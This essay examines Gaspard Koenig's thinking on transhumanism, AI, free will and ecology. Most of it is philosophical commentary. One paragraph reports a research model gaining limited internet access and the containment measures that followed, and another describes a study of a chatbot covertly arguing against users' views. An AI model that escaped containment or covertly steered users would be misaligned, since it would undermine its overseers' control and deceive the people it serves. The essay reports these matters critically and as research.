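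Some critics think that the pressure to improve oneself comes before the technology. Le Dévédec (2021), in *« Sans limites »*, describes a culture of self-improvement and optimisation that extends from the workplace into the details of daily life. *Le transhumanisme au service de l’idéologie du travail* (2023) presents enhancement as a new instrument of capitalist exploitation, by which workers adapt themselves to general competition. This cannot be true of every enhancement, since many people would like a better memory for its own sake. But such pressure explains why a signed consent form is poor evidence of a free choice.

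Koenig has not said when enhancement stops being a free choice. His idea of autonomy suggests that it becomes compulsory once people who refuse it lose something they need in order to run their own lives. By that standard, someone who loses one post to a rival on drugs is only at a disadvantage, but someone who cannot find any skilled work without the drug is being compelled to take it, even if no law requires it.

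A basic income would give the surgeon enough to live on if she refused the drug, but she would still lose her career. A rule that kept the drug legal but forbade employers to demand it would help her more. Koenig could accept such a limit on employers, since he said in 2020 that the worst oppression often comes from the private sector. The rule would still do little against a hospital that never mentions the drug and hires whoever scores highest.

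Implants raise a further problem because a company makes part of the body. *Corps biologique, bionique et numérique* (Quesne, 2022) extends the question of property from the biological body to the bionic one, and to the data that bodies produce. In 2020 the American company Second Sight ran short of money and stopped supporting the retinal implants of more than 350 people. They had chosen the implants freely, but to own their bodies in any useful sense, they would also have needed a right to repair the implants.

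### Max More and the French critics

Max More, a British-born philosopher who helped found modern transhumanism around 1990, also starts from self-ownership. Press material from the French publisher L'échappée describes him as an Oxford-educated "extropian", a name his followers took from "extropy", their term for the opposite of entropy or decay. More argues for "morphological freedom", the freedom to alter one's own body with technology, and he ran Alcor, an American cryonics organisation, for about a decade. He and Koenig would give the retired engineer the same legal answer. But More thinks that overcoming human limits is a good way to live, while Koenig only defends the right to try, and would equally defend someone who wants to grow old and become compost. More also includes copying minds among the changes people might choose, but Koenig considers mind copying a delusion.

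The philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier objects to the aim of transhumanism itself. In a talk on posthumanism, he said that transhumanists are not the heirs of the Enlightenment, because they want to be rid of language, the body and consciousness (Besnier, 2023). Koenig's remarks on digital immortality sound similar, but Besnier is defending an idea of what human beings are, and Koenig has no such idea to impose by law. Koenig has even wondered, following Deleuze, whether to keep the individual as his point of reference.

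Luc Ferry, a philosopher and former education minister, is more interested in regulation. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L’éternité et après* reports that he links transhumanism to deregulated services such as Uber and Airbnb through a single "Anglo-Saxon" ideology of free enterprise, whose forerunners include John Stuart Mill. That description fits Koenig's own intellectual tradition fairly well. Ferry does not condemn all enhancement, and he separates medical improvement from the fantasy of immortality in a machine. He differs from Koenig on who should set the limits, but even on this question, Koenig's approval of a collective decision against cloning brings them closer than the 2015 preface would suggest.

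In *Le transhumanisme est-il un humanisme ?* (2014), the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois (1946–2019) argued that critics of this kind mistake transhumanism's most extravagant dreams for the whole movement. Humanists have always wanted to improve people, mainly through education and better institutions, and he thought transhumanism adds material means to these. He also thought that traditional humanists had never fully absorbed Darwin's ideas and still treated the present human form as more final than it is.

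This is a good reply to Besnier on longer life and better memory, since a woman who wants to be healthy at 120 is hardly trying to escape her body. It works less well in Kurzweil's case, because he is too prominent in the movement for his plans to count as a misreading of it. It also doesn't help the surgeon who would rather not take the drug. Education itself has become compulsory in most countries, largely because people without it do so badly among those who have it.

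## From the geek to artificial intelligence: the 2019 book and after

Four years after the essay, Koenig returned to the subject of the society the geek wants to build. For *La fin de l'individu* ("The End of the Individual", 2019), he travelled through Britain, the United States, China, Israel and Denmark to interview 125 researchers, entrepreneurs, investors, officials and artists about artificial intelligence. He wanted to test the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari's claim that algorithms will put an end to free will.

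### Harari's claim about free will

In the introduction to the book, published in German as *Das Ende des Individuums*, Koenig takes the claim from Harari's bestseller *Homo Deus*. By Koenig's account, Harari argues that liberal societies let people vote and buy what they like, and hold them responsible for their crimes, because they assume that individuals choose freely. Science has undermined that assumption, and AI will give this practical consequences. Once an algorithm knows a woman better than she knows herself and suggests better decisions than she would make, there seems little point in asking for her vote. Harari thinks democracy, the free market and human rights will not survive this.

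The argument treats two different threats to free will as one. The first is that every choice has causes, but if that makes free will an illusion, it was already an illusion before anyone built a computer. The second is that somebody else can now manipulate those causes. Algorithms matter a great deal to this second threat, but it is a problem of power, and people can do something about it.

Koenig is mainly concerned with power. He reverses *libre arbitre*, the French term for free will, to get *arbitre libre*, which according to Le Quotidien du Médecin is his name for a person's own deliberation. A person can deliberate even if that deliberation has causes, and can also lose the habit of deliberating.

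The same review mentions a good example in support of Harari's view. He says AI would have shown him earlier that he was gay and spared him a lot of torment. That would have increased his autonomy, since he would have learned a fact about himself and could then have decided what to do about it. The same argument would not apply if the algorithm had told his parents.

### From compulsion to influence

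The 2019 book keeps the 2015 essay's defence of autonomy and of the right to err, a phrase that Koenig now credits to Isaiah Berlin's writing on Mill. In the essay, the danger was that social pressure and eventually the law would force people to accept the optimum. In the book, companies and governments no longer need force because they can use nudges, small changes in how they present options that steer people without forbidding anything. Koenig concludes that perhaps not every voluntary act is free.

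This gives him a better answer to Google's economist, who had said that readers could always ask for a different book. It also creates a problem for a liberal. A law or a fine is easy to see, but if people can be unfree without coercion, someone has to judge which of their choices are really theirs. A government that took on that job would be the sort of guardian Koenig objects to.

He avoids this by giving individuals the controls. *Digital Feudalism*, an excerpt from the book, describes Qloo, a New York start-up that recommends restaurants to people based on the films or music they like. Its founder, Alex Elias, added some randomness to the recommendations and let users set their own criteria, although he admitted that this made the service less efficient and less profitable. Elias builds the kind of tool that Koenig fears, but agrees with him. By 2019 Koenig is criticizing a type of person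 less than how companies and states use AI.

Data ownership remains his main remedy. He now compares users to medieval serfs, who gave their lord part of the harvest in return for protection and the use of his mill. He is also franker about the drawbacks. In 2016 he accepted slower traffic and perhaps fewer vaccines, but in the book he accepts that data ownership would cause accidents, carbon emissions and broken relationships. The accidents are the hardest to defend, because they would injure particular people who never agreed to the risk.

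Ungern-Sternberg (2021), in *Gaspard Kœnig, La fin de l'individu*, called the book the most stimulating they had read on the subject, but asked whether Koenig was really objecting to utilitarianism. Many applications of AI rest on utilitarianism, but a dictator can use AI for other purposes, and the reviewer hoped that free people can too. The utilitarian reading fits the ladder and traffic examples, where the harm comes from maximising a total. It is less convincing for the chapter in which Koenig imagines art without artists, science without causality and law without anyone responsible, because a science that predicted without explaining would trouble him even if nobody were maximising anything.

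### Is technology neutral?

By 2023 Koenig was making a similar distinction himself. He told Napreenko that technology is neutral and carries no political ideology. He cited *The Dawn of Everything*, in which David Graeber and David Wengrow argue that early communities responded very differently to the first farming tools, with some settling down and others staying nomadic. In his 2024 talk, Koenig added that some communities refused the plough, some tried it and dropped it, and some used it for only half the year.

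These examples show that a society doesn't have to adopt a tool, but they don't show that the tool is neutral. A village might refuse the plough because it has seen ploughing harm the village next door.

Napreenko objected that ideology has often influenced the choices of AI's designers, as the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli has shown, and that these choices predispose the technology to particular uses. Koenig replied that only specific commercial uses carry ideology. He said that people in technology dreamed of an open and libertarian internet in the 1990s, before advertising and targeting took over. He uses AI to identify plants from their leaves and doesn't feel pushed towards anything.

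The reply works well enough for the internet, which carried both the dream and the advertising, but badly for a recommendation system that engineers have trained to keep people watching. The commercial aim shaped that system, so removing the aim would change the technology. In the same interview, Koenig also agreed with the investor Peter Thiel that AI is "a communist thing", and he explains in the book that this is because it centralises and standardises. A technology that does this favours one kind of society over another.

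He would do better to say that technologies tend to favor certain outcomes and that societies can resist them. That claim is enough to support his politics, and it would still let him judge each application by its design and use. He did so in 2020, when he defended France's Covid tracing app to Clément because it was to be voluntary and anonymous, with public source code.

### What Koenig takes from China

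Alexis de Tocqueville went to the United States in the 1830s to see how democracy would work. Koenig thinks anyone who wants to see how a society governed by AI will work must now go to China. He found the people there confident and hard-working, and their optimism contagious. He also wants Europeans to study China as a counterexample, so that they can say exactly what they reject and why.

Koenig's explanation is that AI serves the group, and a Confucian society sees fitting into the group as a virtue, so engineers at Alibaba find it normal to share data with the police. He traces Western thought back to Socrates, who taught people to think for themselves, whereas Confucius advised rulers and never opposed authority.

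This explanation is too neat. In the *Analects*, Confucius tells a minister to oppose his ruler openly rather than deceive him, and Athens put Socrates to death. Koenig's own observations also count against it. France, which has no Confucian tradition, approved smart cameras for the Olympic Games, and some Europeans he met in China had come to accept facial recognition in schools. The appeal of safer streets or more efficient classrooms seems to explain more of the acceptance of these technologies than a 2,500-year-old tradition does.

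Koenig has also praised China for limiting children's time on TikTok, and he has proposed banning social networks in France for people under 16. This is less of a departure from his liberalism than it looks, since Mill did not extend his principle of liberty to children either. But it means Koenig trusts the state to decide when people are old enough to manage their own attention.

### Machines that correlate, and what they can now do

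In 2023 Koenig told Napreenko that a machine only imitates thinking, by correlating the results of human work. It needs millions of labelled pictures to recognise a cat, while a child who has seen one cat will recognise cats for life. In the book he credits the computer scientist Yann LeCun with the point that AI reproduces results, not processes. He applies this to a 2018 headline that an AI had beaten fifteen leading Chinese doctors at diagnosing brain tumours. Thousands of doctors had labelled the scans the AI learned from, so Koenig didn't find it miraculous that together they did better than fifteen of their colleagues.

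That described many systems well in 2018, but it no longer describes what AI can do. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) discusses an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since 2002. OpenAI released the proof on 6 October with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, so almost certainly no fast algorithm can do it. Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged the proof's construction to be completely new. Experts could not have labelled the answer in advance, because none of them knew it.

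Koenig could still deny that the machine thinks, and the proof doesn't settle the question, because a correct result tells us little about whether anything like human understanding produced it. But this distinction between results and understanding is less reassuring than he supposed. He compares neural networks to the wings of an aeroplane, which are only a metaphor for the wings of a bird. Aeroplanes still fly much faster than birds, and machines could likewise outperform people without thinking as they do.

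Koenig dismisses superintelligence on the basis of the same distinction. In a column on the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, he cites the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who stresses the living body's role in thought. Koenig reasons that people can give things meaning and make decisions because they are flesh and blood. In his view, a superintelligence would have no purposes, so it could want neither good nor evil. He considers the fear that it might destroy life an old science-fiction fantasy.

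The last step does not follow, because a chess program has no body and no desires in Damasio's sense, but it still takes its opponent's queen. A far more capable system could pursue a badly chosen goal in the same way.

Koenig also told Napreenko that relatively few AI experts had signed the letter. In his own column, he names two who did, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Russell co-wrote the textbook that Koenig calls the bible of computer science students, though Koenig admits he never finished its introduction.

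Containing a model has since become a practical problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a live connection and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The incident doesn't imply that the model was malevolent, and limited internet access is far from the end of civilisation. But the pause had a real cause, unlike the moratoria "for invented reasons" that Koenig said in 2023 he disliked.

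Koenig also thought fears of mass unemployment were unfounded. He expected AI to remove only jobs that were already mechanical, and pointed out that chess is more popular than ever although machines have long beaten people at it. The comparison is weak because people watch chess out of interest in the players, while people who call a helpline mainly want their problem solved.

### Text that nobody can check

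In 2023, Koenig did take seriously the danger of text without sources. While writing about philosophers and the earth, he asked ChatGPT for remarks on compost and received a perfect quotation attributed to the fourth book of Rousseau's *Emile*. He read the whole volume and found nothing like it. When he complained, the chatbot apologised, which he explained by saying that an apology is the most likely reply to a complaint. He called ChatGPT the opposite of Wikipedia, and in his column he compared the threat to the idea of truth with a "cognitive nuclear bomb".

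Koenig overstated the case when he said that such text can be neither verified nor refuted, since he had just refuted some. The problem is that checking it takes much longer than generating it. The chatbot invented the quotation in a few seconds, but Koenig had to go through a whole volume of Rousseau to be sure it was false. Few readers will check a remark about compost that carefully. Lean checks mathematical proofs automatically, so a reader can trust the result without trusting the person or program that wrote it. Koenig's warning still applies to history, politics and biography, where no program can do this checking.

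### Covert persuasion and the loss of habit

Koenig feared in 2019 that AI could steer people without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) tested this on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. A chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single, openly persuasive conversation with the chatbot moved opinion by 21 points.

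On this evidence, hidden influence does not easily change people's political opinions, at least on economic policy. The larger effect is not obviously a threat to autonomy, since someone who changes her mind after hearing what she knows is an argument may be deliberating just as Koenig wants. Whether she is depends on the quality of the argument, which the 21-point change does not measure.

The experiment doesn't address most of his worry, though, because it measured an opinion about policy. A driver who follows the blue line on a screen has stopped choosing a route without changing any opinion, and a service can cause this with a convenient default, without persuading her.

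Koenig's later writing is about this loss of habit. In February 2025, the week of the AI summit in Paris, he updated Microsoft Word and found that Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, was offering to write for him. In a column that Worldcrunch published in English, he called it "the Waze of thought" and warned that people eventually lose their free will if they stop exercising it. He cited neurological studies of chauffeurs who obey a navigation app all day and whose decision-making brain regions supposedly shrink. He didn't name the studies, and the best-known research on drivers' brains, which looked at London taxi drivers, concerns memory for places.

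Koenig's argument about his own craft is stronger. He says that a writer develops a style by making mistakes in early drafts and removing repetitions one by one, so a tool that does this tedious work also removes the chance to learn from it. That is plausible for a novelist, but less so for a clerk with forty routine letters to send. Koenig also says that signing an email one didn't write is an abdication of all dignity. This is an odd position for someone who used to write a minister's speeches, and an autonomous person can decide to delegate.

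The column also undermines his claim that technology is neutral. He complains that Copilot works by correlation and so pulls each writer back towards the average. This objection is to how the tool works, and would still apply if Microsoft gave it away. His practical demand that using AI remain a conscious choice is more modest and easier to accept. Microsoft could meet it by turning Copilot off by default.

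### The turn to ecology

AI is no longer Koenig's main subject. In his November 2024 talk, he said he had spent about ten years promoting classical liberalism before he began to study ecology, which he now considers the major issue of our time. He thinks liberalism and ecology are in conflict, because the way people have used their freedom over the past fifty years threatens the conditions they need to live.

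Koenig calls the belief that technology will save everything ridiculous, and compares those who hold it to the long-tailed macaques of Koram, an island off Thailand. When overfishing left the macaques only small oysters, they developed new tools to open them. He says AI and drones may help farmers, but he looks for the core of the solution in living soil and local democracy. His novel *Aqua* (2026) sets this disagreement in a village in Normandy, where a civil servant from Paris wants to modernise the water network and a grocer defends the traditional spring.

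In *Gaspard Kœnig ou la trahison du libéralisme*, Lepeltier (2026) accuses Koenig of turning his back on modernity and opening the way to a poorer and less free society. The charge about poverty has some force, since Koenig wants to end the pursuit of growth for its own sake. The charge about freedom is harder to sustain because he rejects both central planning and a green dictatorship, though he admits he has no concrete political path to the society he wants.

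Koenig's turn to ecology complicates his older idea that people should own their personal data. Locke held that a man who picks an apple owns it because he has mixed his labour with nature. Koenig now replies that bees, earthworms and bacteria also helped to produce the apple, and that property rights therefore cannot be absolute. The same reasoning applies to data. A driver's location is valuable to Waze largely because thousands of other drivers share theirs, so her claim to its full value is no stronger than the picker's claim to the apple.
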